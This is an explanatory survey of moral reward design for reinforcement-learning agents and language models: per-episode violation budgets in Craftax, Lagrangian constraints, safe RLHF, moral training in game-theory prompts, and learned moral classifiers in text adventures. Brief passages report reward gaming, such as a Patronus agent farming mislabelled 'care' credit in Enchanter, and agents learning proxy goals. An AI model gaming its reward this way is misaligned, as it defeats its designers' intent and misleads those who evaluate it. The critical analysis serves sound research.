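Suppose two agents earn 30 points in every episode. One breaks a rule once per episode, while the other breaks it ten times in one episode out of ten and never in the other nine. Both average 30 points and one violation per episode. Now define an episode's utility as its points if it contains at most one violation, and zero otherwise. Applying this utility to the averages gives 30 for both agents. Applying it to each episode and then averaging gives 30 for the first agent but 27 for the second, because one episode in ten counts for nothing.

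If *u* is a weighted sum, the two formulas always give the same answer, so these agents rank equally under any moral weight. But judging each episode separately doesn't always favour the steadier agent. With a budget of zero violations, the first agent's points never count, while the second agent still scores 27.

The right formula depends on who bears the result. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about its average power consumption. But a patient who will undergo a treatment only once cares about how good their own outcome is, so the average of the utility is the better measure.

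### Trade-offs that no weight selects

Moral weights have another limitation. Suppose an agent has three policies, and its total reward is its points minus *w* times its violations:

| Policy | Points | Violations | Total at *w* = 1 | Total at *w* = 1.5 | Total at *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthless | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Moderate | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Clean | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The moderate policy scores higher than the ruthless one only if *w* is above 2, and higher than the clean one only if *w* is below 1, so no weight makes the agent prefer it to both. As *w* rises past 1.5, the agent goes from four violations to none. Designers can ignore compromises like the moderate policy when they use the Barcelona group's method for the civility game, but not when they want the agent to adopt one.

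Judged by averages, the moderate policy is worse than tossing a coin before each episode to choose between the ruthless and clean policies. The coin toss averages 7 points and 2 violations, one point more than the moderate policy, but half of its episodes contain four violations. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) warns that randomising can be inappropriate or unethical, for example when a coin toss would decide a patient's treatment. Under a limit of two violations per episode, the moderate policy is the best choice, because the ruthless policy's points then don't count.

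Shah and Jeewa (2025) demonstrated the problem in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, using Deep Sea Treasure, a game in which a submarine can reach more valuable treasure by travelling further. Their version of the game has ten best trade-offs. They trained agents with 11 weightings of treasure and travel time, but the agents found only the two extremes, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one. An algorithm that keeps the objectives separate found nine of the ten.

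A better reward function doesn't fully solve this. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if a single reward function ranks all policies in the same order as some combination of several objectives, a weighted sum of those objectives gives that order too. No single reward can therefore express "score as many points as possible while keeping average violations below a limit", except in trivial cases such as when every policy meets the limit. A reward exists that makes the moderate policy the best of the three, but the designer can write it only if they already know they want that policy.

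### Four ways to train the agent

The simplest of the four methods in Craftax was a fixed penalty of 10 points for each violation. One version also ended the episode at the first violation, another ended it at the fourth, and a third did not end it for violations.

In the second method, a weight sweep, Singh and colleagues trained separate agents with the 10-point penalty multiplied by 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, so the penalty for a violation ranged from 1 to 100 points.

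The third method, a Lagrangian constraint, adjusts the penalty during training. The designer chooses a budget *d* for the average number of violations per episode. After each update of the policy, the penalty λ changes by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - d)$$

where $\hat C$ is the recent average and η controls the speed of adjustment. The penalty rises while violations are over budget and falls while they are under it, but never below zero. Singh and colleagues tried budgets of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.

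In the three-policy example, a budget of two violations would make this penalty rise past 1.5, and the agent would then switch to the clean policy. The penalty would then fall until the agent became ruthless again. In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain that the usual guarantees for such methods apply to a random choice among all the policies produced during training. Any one of those policies may break the limit badly, and in practice people deploy the last one. Lu and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the square of the shortfall, and prove that the last policy then comes close to the best policy that meets the limit. But the limit still applies to an average, so a few episodes can go badly wrong.

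The fourth method applies a budget within each episode. If an episode ends with *R* points and *v* violations, its utility is

$$u = \sigma\big(12(\tau - v)\big)\,R - \rho v, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ works like a gate. It is close to 1 while the number of violations is below τ and close to 0 once it is above. For a budget of one violation, Singh and colleagues set τ to 1.5 and the charge ρ to 1. For a strict ban, they used 0.5 and 10. An episode with 35 points then has these utilities:

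| Violations | Budget of one | Strict ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0 | 34.9 |
| 1 | 33.9 | −9.9 |
| 2 | −1.9 | −20.0 |
| 3 | −3.0 | −30.0 |

The penalty still matters after the gate has closed, because without it an agent already over budget would have no reason to avoid further kills.

To train on this utility, Singh and colleagues reward the agent at each step with the change in utility since the previous step. These changes add up to the utility of the whole episode, and a second kill cancels nearly all the reward earned so far. The agent also needs to see its running totals, since the effect of killing a cow on its utility depends on whether it has already killed one. The sum is exact only without discounting, but the agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which Singh and colleagues estimate shifted scores by up to 3 or 4 points.

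### What happened in the worst episodes

Singh and colleagues tested all the agents in the same environment, with no penalties and no early endings, so that every violation counted. The methods did equally well on average points and average violations. Each scored 5 or 6 points lower when it reduced violations almost to zero.

To compare individual episodes, they picked agents with similar scores under the No Killing rule and tested each over about 2,400 episodes:

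| | Per-episode budget of 1 | Adaptive penalty, average budget of 0.5 | Weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average points | 34.2 | 34.3 | 35.3 |
| Kills per 1,000 steps | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Episodes with more than one kill | 0.4% | 1.3% | 13.8% |
| Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes | 1.04 | 1.14 | 2.20 |

The agent from the weight sweep has the worst figure, 2.20, but it also killed almost twice as often on average. It scored a point more, which puts it at a disadvantage because higher scores in this game come with more kills. Singh and colleagues instead call the comparison generous to it because of the extra point. This agent lost 1 point per kill, and the next weight they tried was 3 points per kill. A weight in between might have produced a closer match.

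The comparison with the adaptive penalty is fairer because those two agents had nearly the same score and the same rate of killing. The difference in the number of episodes with more than one kill, roughly 10 compared with 31, is statistically significant but small. Singh and colleagues say the adaptive penalty "leaks past the same budget", which is a little unfair because its target was an average of half a kill per episode. It met that target almost exactly, and it was not designed to prevent second kills.

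The per-episode agent could also see its running totals, which might have given it an advantage. To test this, Singh and colleagues showed the same totals to agents trained on a weighted sum. One of these scored 32.5 points and averaged 1.12 kills in its worst tenth of episodes, much like an ordinary weighted agent that scored 32.9 points and averaged 1.18. This control agent gave up more points than the per-episode agent and still killed more in its worst episodes, so the extra information doesn't explain the result.

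Larger kill budgets did not raise scores. With budgets of one, two and four kills, agents scored 34.2, 34.0 and 33.2 points, while the average number of kills in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10. Singh and colleagues conclude that most of the temptation comes from the first kill, probably because Craftax rewards each achievement only once per episode. But an agent with a budget of four could have copied the agent with a budget of one and scored a point more. Either training missed the better policy or the difference is noise, which is plausible with only three training runs per setting.

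Under the Sustainability rule, the gap was much larger. The worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations with the per-episode budget and 3.73 with the adaptive penalty, at about the same score. However, Singh and colleagues also report that the per-episode agent exceeded its budget in 10% of episodes. If so, the worst tenth of all its episodes must average at least 2 violations, not 1.14. The 1.14 is presumably an average over three training runs, which can hide a bad run just as an average over episodes can hide a bad episode. At least one run presumably went much worse than the others, and one run under this rule did collapse.

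The programs that detect violations also have faults. The Proportional Force detector measures only distance, so it records a violation when an agent kills an archer who is shooting at it from six squares away. The No Killing detector misses a kill if a new creature takes the dead one's place in the game's memory during the same step.

Singh and colleagues also tried training a neural network to reproduce their utility from ranked pairs of episodes. For Proportional Force, no episode in the training data had more than one violation, and the network learned to rate a high-scoring episode with three violations above one with a single violation.

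### Average limits in language models

Language models can have the same problem. Developers often train them to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harmfulness of their answers below a limit. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example of two answers with harm scores of −10 and 5, where any score above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model passes even though one answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation".

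Their remedy is to count every score below 0 as 0, so that a very safe answer can't offset an unsafe one. When they trained the model Alpaca-7B this way, 96% of its answers were safe, compared with 91% under a limit on the average score. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 72% and 51%. The model also became more helpful, so the extra safety didn't come from refusing more requests.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole range of a model's harm scores with that of the model before safety training. The seven versions tested differ in how much weight they give to the worst answers. The version that considered only the worst answers produced 97% safe answers, compared with 93% under a limit on average harm, but it was less helpful. Two other versions produced slightly fewer safe answers than the average limit did.

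*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) defends averages on practical grounds. It expects that a limit on every possible answer would make optimisation brittle, because training would depend on the single worst one. Peng and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem because it still averages the harm scores after removing the credit for safe answers.

### Whether a budget of one kill is a moral rule

The agent with a budget of one kill still killed a harmless creature in about half its episodes, as Singh and colleagues expected. They estimated that a kill was worth about 2.5 points and set the penalty at 1 point so that the agent would still gain from killing and use its budget.

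The strict ban worked well, with about 6 kills per million steps and a score of 30.9. But the plain 10-point penalty, with play continuing after a violation, led to only about 23 kills per million steps and a score of 31.8. A designer who believes that killing these animals is simply wrong can use an ordinary large penalty, and gains little from the more complicated utility.

Singh and colleagues argue that each episode should be judged separately because good conduct in one doesn't undo harm in another. The same is true within an episode, since sparing a second cow doesn't bring back the first. Their argument is therefore a reason to count every kill, however the kills are spread across episodes, and by that measure the per-episode agent did no better than the agent with the adaptive penalty.

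Per-episode budgets make more sense when concentrated harm is worse than the same harm spread out. A forest may recover from losing one tree a year but not from losing ten at once. The Sustainability rule already includes such a budget, since the first 8 units of wood carry no penalty.

The designer must then decide what period the budget covers. A Craftax episode ends when the player dies or time runs out, and the budget then resets, so halving the length of episodes would double the kills allowed in the same amount of play. Mertens and colleagues argue that some problems need limits over several periods at once. In their example, workers handle toxic substances, and harm rises steeply at a dose of around 25 in a day or 400 in a month. The most skilled worker receives about 17.5 a day from the most dangerous task, which is safe on any single day but adds up to 525 over a month.

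A more plausible exception to a ban on killing would be necessity, for example when the agent will starve before its plants ripen. A budget doesn't capture this, because it treats a kill for convenience the same as a kill to survive. To make the exception, the moral term would have to depend on how hungry the agent is and what other food it can reach.

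## Language models trained on moral payoffs in games

The agents in Craftax and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma begin training with no knowledge, so a moral reward can teach them only about their own game. A language model has already learned from text that includes a great deal about promises, fairness and betrayal, so moral training in one game might teach it a principle that it also applies elsewhere. Tennant and colleagues tested this on Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google language model with about two billion parameters, using some of the rewards they had designed for simpler agents.

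### One small model, four rewards

Before each round of the prisoner's dilemma, the model received a prompt with both players' previous moves and the payoff matrix from the first section (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defects). The prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2" and never mentioned cooperation or the name of the game, so that the model couldn't just rely on training text about the prisoner's dilemma. The model had to reply with only one of the two labels, and it lost 6 points for any other reply.

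A training run lasted 1,000 episodes. When the opponent played tit-for-tat, each episode had five rounds, so the model made 5,000 decisions. Tennant and colleagues averaged five runs for each reward:

| Reward | Behaviour learned against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| Own payoff | defects |
| Deontological: −3 for defecting if the other cooperated in the previous round | almost never defects against a cooperator, and mostly cooperates |
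| Utilitarian: sum of both payoffs | cooperates |
| Own payoff plus the deontological penalty | cooperates about half the time, but avoids defecting against a cooperator |

The last reward combines a task reward with a moral term, a combination that the earlier study of simple agents did not include. When two models trained against each other, the results were similar, though the models defected slightly more under the utilitarian and combined rewards.

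Tennant and colleagues also trained models to maximize their own payoff for 500 episodes and then trained them on a moral reward for another 500. These models partly unlearned their selfish play. By the end of training they cooperated less than models given a moral reward throughout, which had received twice as much moral training, but the two groups played similarly in later tests.

It is hard to judge how moral the model was before training, because it rarely gave a legal answer then, even when the prompt told it to act as a utilitarian or a deontologist.

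### Looking one round ahead

Tennant and colleagues call the selfish model's steady defection against tit-for-tat a "classic Nash Equilibrium". But as shown in the first section, cooperating with tit-for-tat earns a higher payoff when the discount factor exceeds 1/3. Even at lower discount factors, the two strategies are not an equilibrium, because the tit-for-tat player loses a point by cooperating in the first round with a player who always defects.

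The selfish model therefore behaved as if future rounds hardly mattered. The most likely explanation is that training credited each answer only with the payoff from its own round, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.

The combined reward supports this explanation. If the other player has just cooperated, defecting earns the model 1 extra point but brings a 3-point penalty. If the other player has just defected, there is no penalty, so the model gains 1 point by defecting. A model that maximizes only the next round's reward should therefore copy its opponent's last move, which is tit-for-tat. When two tit-for-tat players start with random moves, they always cooperate in a quarter of games, always defect in another quarter, and take turns cooperating in the rest. On average, each cooperates in half of all rounds, as the trained model did. A learner that gave enough weight to future rewards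 would have cooperated almost always, since one cooperative move is enough to make a tit-for-tat player cooperate again.

A short horizon makes the experiment a cleaner test of the moral rewards, because self-interest alone did not lead the selfish model to cooperate. The other models' cooperation must therefore have come from their moral rewards.

### A value or a habit

To test whether the training carried over, Tennant and colleagues renamed the moves "action3" and "action4" and had the models play four other games against an opponent that moved at random. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers, so the labels "cooperate" and "defect" are arbitrary. In the defective coordination game, both players do best if both choose the move labelled "defect". The table gives the players' total payoff for each outcome and the average total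 for each move against a random opponent.

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Average if the model cooperates | Average if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

The utilitarian model nearly always cooperated in every game. Against this opponent, only the defective coordination game can distinguish a model that values the total from one that always cooperates, and there the model's choice lowered the total by 3 points per round. Its training could not have taught it the difference, because in the prisoner's dilemma cooperating raises the total by 2 points whatever the other player does, so "maximise the total" and "always cooperate" earn the same reward. For the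 same reason, the CoinRun agent learned to run right instead of learning to reach the coin.

The deontological model did better by its own standard, since it almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the games. But this norm makes moral sense only if the move labelled "cooperate" helps the other player. In defective coordination, following the norm can mean choosing the move that could give both players 1 point instead of the move that could give both 4.

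Other tests suggest that the models had learned to respond to particular words and positions. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of action1 and action2, the models tended to keep choosing the same word. As a result, the selfish model appeared very moral and the morally trained models appeared less moral. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff matrix had a similar effect, but reversing only one made little difference.

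One prompt replaced the matrix with a scenario in which two flatmates must each decide whether to clean or wait for the other to clean. The models' answers were closer to random, but the morally trained ones leaned towards cleaning. This result is ambiguous because cleaning was action3, and a model that had learned to choose the lower-numbered action would also choose cleaning.

The evidence therefore suggests that the utilitarian model, at least, learned a habit more than a value. The deontological model learned a more sophisticated habit, since its choice depended on the other player's last move, but copying that move would explain most of its behavior. The prompt made the problem worse by asking which action would achieve the "highest possible score in points". The moral rewards trained the model to give an answer that was often wrong for that question.

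A better training set would vary the names of the moves, the order of the matrix and the games themselves, including some in which defecting raises the total payoff. A larger model might also generalise better. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) extends the method to models with 8 to 27 billion parameters and adds rewards for written reasoning.

### What if everyone did the same?

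Economists have proposed a moral term that differs from both the utilitarian and the deontological rewards. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, describe a player who weighs their own payoff against the payoff they would get if everyone acted as they do. If π(*x*, *y*) is the payoff from playing *x* against *y*, the player's utility is

$$u = (1-k)\,\pi(x,y) + k\,\pi(x,x)$$

where *k*, the degree of morality, is a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the player is selfish. At 1 the player follows a version of Kant's categorical imperative, acting only on a rule that they could want everyone to follow.

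The stag hunt from the study of simple agents shows how this differs from altruism. Two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 2 each, and if only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector 4. Suppose the other player is going to defect, and let *w* be the weight that an altruist gives to the other's payoff:

| Own move | Selfish payoff | Homo moralis | Altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
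| Cooperate | 1 | (1 − *k*) + 5*k* = 1 + 4*k* | 1 + 4*w* |
| Defect | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2*w* |

Homo moralis cooperates with the defector once *k* exceeds 1/4, while the altruist needs a weight above 1/2. The thresholds differ because the altruist counts the 2 points the defector actually gains from being helped, whereas Homo moralis counts the 5 points each player would get if both cooperated, even though the defector will not cooperate.

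Altruism and morality differ even more in defective coordination. If both players are stuck on the move that pays 1 each, an altruist has no reason to switch alone, because both would then get 0. Homo moralis switches once *k* exceeds 1/4, because the other move would pay 4 each if both chose it. Alger and Weibull (2017) prove in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* that morality, unlike altruism, can remove the worse equilibrium in such games. But if only one player is moral, that player switches alone and both get 0.

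Partly moral players can also do worse than selfish ones. In the prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 5, a player with *k* = 0.4 values exploiting a cooperator at 3.4 and cooperating with one at 3, but against a defector values cooperating at 1.2 and defecting at 1. Two selfish players with a discount factor of at least 1/2 can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever after any defection. This threat doesn't work between two players with *k* = 0.4, because they are tempted to defect but would not carry it out. Alger and Weibull show that altruists can have the same problem.

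They originally studied these preferences as a question about evolution. They found that when players can't see one another's preferences, natural selection favours a degree of morality equal to the matching process's "index of assortativity", which measures how much more likely players are to meet their own type than they would be by chance. This finding helps explain why such preferences might exist, but it doesn't show whether a designer should want them.

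### Teaching the formula to GPT-4o

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026, first released in July 2025), Lu, Dhanda and colleagues used this utility to train OpenAI's GPT-4o. They computed the best strategy for a player with *k* = 0.5 and trained the model to reproduce the calculation and the answer, without giving it a reward. They trained a second version on a purely selfish player's answers. Each version learned from 400 examples, all from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying.

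Before this training, GPT-4o cooperated in 97% of its choices as first mover and in 98% of its replies to a cooperator, almost regardless of the payoffs. Prompting it to be selfish or moral didn't produce consistent behaviour, but training did, within the same game. When moving second, the selfish version never repaid cooperation, while the moral version repaid it 89% of the time on average.

The exception for the moral version was a game in which mutual cooperation gave each player 45 points, while exploiting a cooperator gave the exploiter 90 and the victim 10. There it reciprocated cooperation only 32% of the time. Each player was equally likely to move first or second, so if everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, they would average 50 points rather than 45. Defecting when moving second therefore follows from the formula, though many people would still call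 it betrayal.

Outside the training game, both versions often departed from their formulas. In one trust game, player 2 could return money, leaving both players with 50 points, or keep it, leaving player 2 with 90 and player 1 with 10. Both policies average 50 points across the two roles, so the moral half of the formula gives them equal scores, while the selfish half gives keeping the money a higher score. The moral version returned the money every time. The selfish version returned it in 82% of cases, although keeping it would have earned 40 more points.

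In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. When accepting an unequal offer paid 15 points and rejecting it paid 10, accepting was better under either formula, but the selfish version always rejected and the moral version accepted only 2% of the time.

Some of GPT-4o's original preferences probably survived the training. Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function to each version's choices, estimating *k* and a separate weight for guilt about being ahead. The moral version's estimated *k* was 0.41, close to the intended 0.5. The training examples assumed no guilt, but the moral version's guilt weight was still 0.44, compared with 0.61 in the original model.

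### Cars and prices

Lu and colleagues also asked the models about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. The models rated their willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives on a scale from 0 to 100. The selfish version's rating was 87.5 when it imagined riding with a coworker, but 20 when it imagined riding with a relative. The moral version's rating was about 66 in both cases. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence of stable moral preferences, but the untrained model was nearly as consistent, at 71 and 66. The selfish version also rated its willingness to buy a car that always protects its passengers at 0 in all 200 sessions when riding with a relative, which looks odd for a selfish buyer.

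The final test was a market with two competing firms, each run by a copy of the same model. If each firm maximises its own profit in a single round, both charge 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.93. With a prompt that encouraged competition, two moral models often settled on prices slightly below 1.47, while two untrained models stayed above it. With a prompt that emphasised long-run profit, all the models charged more than 1.47, but the moral ones charged the least. Each combination of pairing and prompt had only three runs of 300 rounds.

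The lower prices are good for customers, but the utility function doesn't explain them. It includes only the players' profits, and the customers aren't players. A firm that considers what would happen if its competitor charged the same price finds that the monopoly price is the most profitable. In this market, two firms with *k* = 0.5 should each charge about 1.71 in a single round, more than two selfish firms would. The training may have made the model more inclined to act in ways that people usually call fair, which would also fit its generosity in the trust game. That might be welcome, but a designer could not have predicted it from the utility function.

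The fine-tuned model also got better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules and lost little factual accuracy. The formula is unrelated to either ability, so this too suggests a broader change in the model.

### Models without moral training in games

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tests how language models behave when a game gives them a financial reason to do wrong. Its benchmark, MoralSim, places nine models in business versions of the prisoner's dilemma and of a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared fund. In one story, two companies are building language models and can train them on data that violates users' privacy. If only one does, it gets 75% of the new users, but if both do, watchdogs notice and the market shrinks. Another story is about honestly reporting earnings to a business partner, and a third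 about making a household cleaner without harming the environment.

The prompts didn't tell the models what to aim for. In the main tests, each model faced one opponent that always cooperated and another that always defected. The table shows how much six of the nine models cooperated, with and without a moral story. In the public goods game, the score is the share of its money the model contributed.

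| Model | Neutral story | Moral story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Every model cooperated more when the story had moral stakes. In the neutral games here, GPT-4o cooperated only 20% of the time, whereas it nearly always cooperated in Lu and colleagues' experiments. The games differed in several ways, including repetition and memory of earlier rounds, so a cooperation rate from one set-up is a poor guide to a model's behaviour in another. However, Backmann and colleagues found that merely rewording their prompts changed the score by only about 2 percentage points.

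Backmann and colleagues conclude that no model was consistently moral, but their score is strict because it treats every defection as immoral, including retaliation. A tit-for-tat player would score only a little over 50% in the prisoner's dilemma, since half its opponents always defect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose moves matched its opponent's previous move most closely, may have lost much of its score by retaliating. Retaliation is easier to justify when a partner has already broken a contract than in the privacy story, where it harms users who have done nothing wrong.

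Most models nevertheless behaved best in the contract story and worst in the privacy story. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models cooperated more with a partner than with a competitor. Training on a utilitarian reward would not necessarily improve their behavior in the privacy story, because the sum of the two companies' profits leaves out the users' privacy, just as the payoffs in the civility game left out the value of a clean street.

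The models also cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game for them. GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest moral score, stayed above the survival threshold in only 52% of the rounds when it was at risk, compared with 86% under the neutral story. Qwen3-235B always stayed above it.

These models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may score differently. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem with training models for the group's benefit. In two games about shared resources, a Qwen model's team never succeeded before this training and usually succeeded afterwards. But across the four games tested, more cooperation did not always bring more team success or higher total welfare. A designer who measures only how often models cooperate could fail to notice that a training method makes the group worse off.

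## Learned judges: scoring the morality of text and reasoning

A penalty for defecting against a cooperator requires identifying which move is the defection. The designer can label that move in a payoff matrix, but cannot label every possible input in advance when an agent acts by typing sentences or when the score applies to a paragraph of reasoning. Researchers therefore often replace the formula with a second model trained to give the text a moral score.

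### A classifier in a text adventure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tested this idea on 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s games company. The player types commands and reads what happens. Over six months, a group of students went through more than 400,000 lines of source code and marked the morally significant events as good or bad, for the player or for others, with a severity from 1 to 3. Killing a person is rated 3 and theft 2. The games' own points are a poor moral guide, since 17.2% of the actions that earn points in expert solutions are immoral by these annotations.

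The agent used the language model GPT-2 to propose commands and a Q-learning network to estimate the value of each. Hendrycks and colleagues meant the annotations only for evaluation, so the agent relied on a classifier they had made by training another language model, RoBERTa, on everyday situations labelled as right or wrong. The classifier received each command as a short sentence beginning with "I" and returned a score. Commands that scored above a fixed threshold counted as immoral.

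They used these verdicts in two ways. The first was an ordinary moral term, which subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action. The second was a filter, which subtracted 10 from the estimated value of an immoral command before the agent chose. They also tried both methods with the true annotations in place of the classifier. Harm here is the total severity of the agent's immoral acts towards others in an episode:

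| Method | Harm per episode | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|---|
| No moral term | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Changed reward, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Filter, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Changed reward, true annotations | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Filter, true annotations | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The filter worked better partly because its penalty was much larger. The agent chose commands at random, with odds that depended exponentially on their estimated values. Lowering a value by 0.5 multiplies a command's odds by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, so an agent that has learned the penalty perfectly will still choose the command fairly often. Lowering it by 10 divides the odds by about 22,000. A penalty of 10 in the reward might have closed much of the gap by the end of training. But the agent would have had to do harm to learn from the penalty, whereas the filter reduced harm from the start.

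Changing the reward has an advantage over the filter because a reward can depend on a command's consequences, while the filter judges the command before anything has happened. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest combining the two.

### What the classifier misread

The filter left 1.90 points of harm when it used the classifier and 0.13 when it used the true annotations, so the classifier's mistakes account for nearly all of the remaining harm. The classifier was given only the command, without the scene, and "I push the button" can be harmless or deadly depending on what the button does. In a test of hard cases, it was right only 63.4% of the time even with complete written scenarios. In three of the 25 games, the agent did more harm with the classifier than without any moral guidance.

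Another classifier, trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is, allowed more harm overall (2.44) but was better at preventing the worst acts, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not show. Harm from acts of severity 3 averaged 0.040 per episode, compared with 0.054 for the classifier trained on right and wrong.

The bachelor's thesis *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text* (Lubbers, 2023) describes odder mistakes. One scorer never marked killing a troll as immoral, however the command was worded, and adding a full stop to a sentence could reverse the verdict. Another added up ratings for individual words, so it rated "Killing is bad" as immoral.

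The low completion rates limit what the Jiminy Cricket results show about how much good behaviour reduces an agent's game score. Expert solutions contain few unnecessary immoral acts, yet they average 14.12 points of harm per episode, so an agent that avoids all harm probably can't finish some games. Agents that earn less than 4% of the available points rarely reach the places where they must choose between avoiding harm and making progress. Lubbers annotated one game by hand and gave morality a weight of 100,000, and most of the resulting agents got stuck repeating actions that did not advance the game.

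### Five scores instead of one

A single score doesn't show why an action is wrong. Sagar, in *Patronus*, replaced it with five dimensions from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of the concerns behind people's moral judgments. Each dimension pairs a virtue with a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation. The agent adjusts the estimated value of each command to

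$$Q' = Q - 10\sum_i w_i\,(\text{vice}_i - \text{virtue}_i)$$

where each vice and virtue is 0 or 1 and $w_i$ is the weight of that dimension. By changing the weights, a designer can make an agent care more about fairness than loyalty, for instance. But the formula still adds everything into one number, so with equal weights an act of care cancels an act of betrayal.

Sagar had a language model, Qwen3-14B, relabel the annotated events in five of the games. It did this three times, and the three sets of labels agreed closely. But when Sagar checked 150 of the labels by hand, 29 were entirely wrong and another 15 were debatable or incomplete. Close agreement between repeated runs therefore doesn't show that the labels are correct.

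One kind of labelling mistake in the game Enchanter had a large effect. A player who tries to enter a dangerous area gets a warning and stays put. The language model labelled these warnings as care, so the agent received moral credit for trying to walk into danger. An agent with weights based on the survey answers of American political moderates exploited this most. Its care score averaged 2.65 over the five games but only 0.0025 without Enchanter. Like the circling drone, it had found an easy source of reward, but here the fault was in a learned label rather than a formula.

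The reduction in vices was more robust. Without Enchanter, Sagar's agent with equal weights accumulated 0.02 points of vice for each percent of the game completed, compared with 0.06 for an agent without moral guidance and 0.07 for one with the original classifier. But Sagar's agent acted on the same labels used to measure vice, while the classifier relied on the wording of a command. The result therefore doesn't show that five dimensions are better than one. Nearly two-thirds of the labels were for harm, so most of the other dimensions had little opportunity to affect the result.

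### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the decision

A language model can explain its decisions, and a reward can score the explanation too. In *MoralReason*, first released in November 2025, An and Du (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow one of three moral frameworks: utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics. They started with 680 two-option dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned through every dilemma under each framework and picked an option, which became that framework's label. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will. The utilitarian label is to kill him, and the other two are to refuse.

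The reward has two parts:

- **Decision:** 3 points for choosing the framework's option, −1 for choosing the other and −3 for giving no clear decision.
- **Reasoning:** 0.3 points for each word from the framework's keyword list that appears in the reasoning, up to a maximum of 2.

Fixed rules compute both parts, so the learned judgment enters only through the labels. Training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same dilemma, here four, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

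An and Du capped the keyword reward so that moral vocabulary could not make up for a wrong decision. A wrong answer with seven keywords scores 1, while a right answer with none scores 3. But the cap only helps when a group contains both right and wrong decisions. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and contain 0, 1, 2 and 7 keywords. They score −1, −0.7, −0.4 and 1. Training makes the last answer more likely because it scores above the group's average of about −0.28. When all four decisions are right, the scores again differ only because of keywords.

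### Results on unseen dilemmas

An and Du trained on 119 dilemmas where the frameworks disagreed and tested on 50 others, with a prompt that mentioned no framework. Each row of the table gives one model's alignment scores, which add up to about 1:

| Model | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
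| Trained on deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

The deontological score rose by 0.450 and the utilitarian score by 0.757. Training on virtue ethics only lowered the virtue score.

These scores are not accuracy rates. If $s_f$ is the share of framework $f$'s labels that the model agrees with, its score is

$$\frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_{g} e^{s_g/\tau}}$$

where the sum covers all three frameworks. A small temperature τ turns modest differences in agreement into large differences in score. With τ = 0.1, for example, a model that agreed with 60% of the deontological labels, 51% of the utilitarian ones and 39% of the virtue ones would have almost exactly the scores in the last row.

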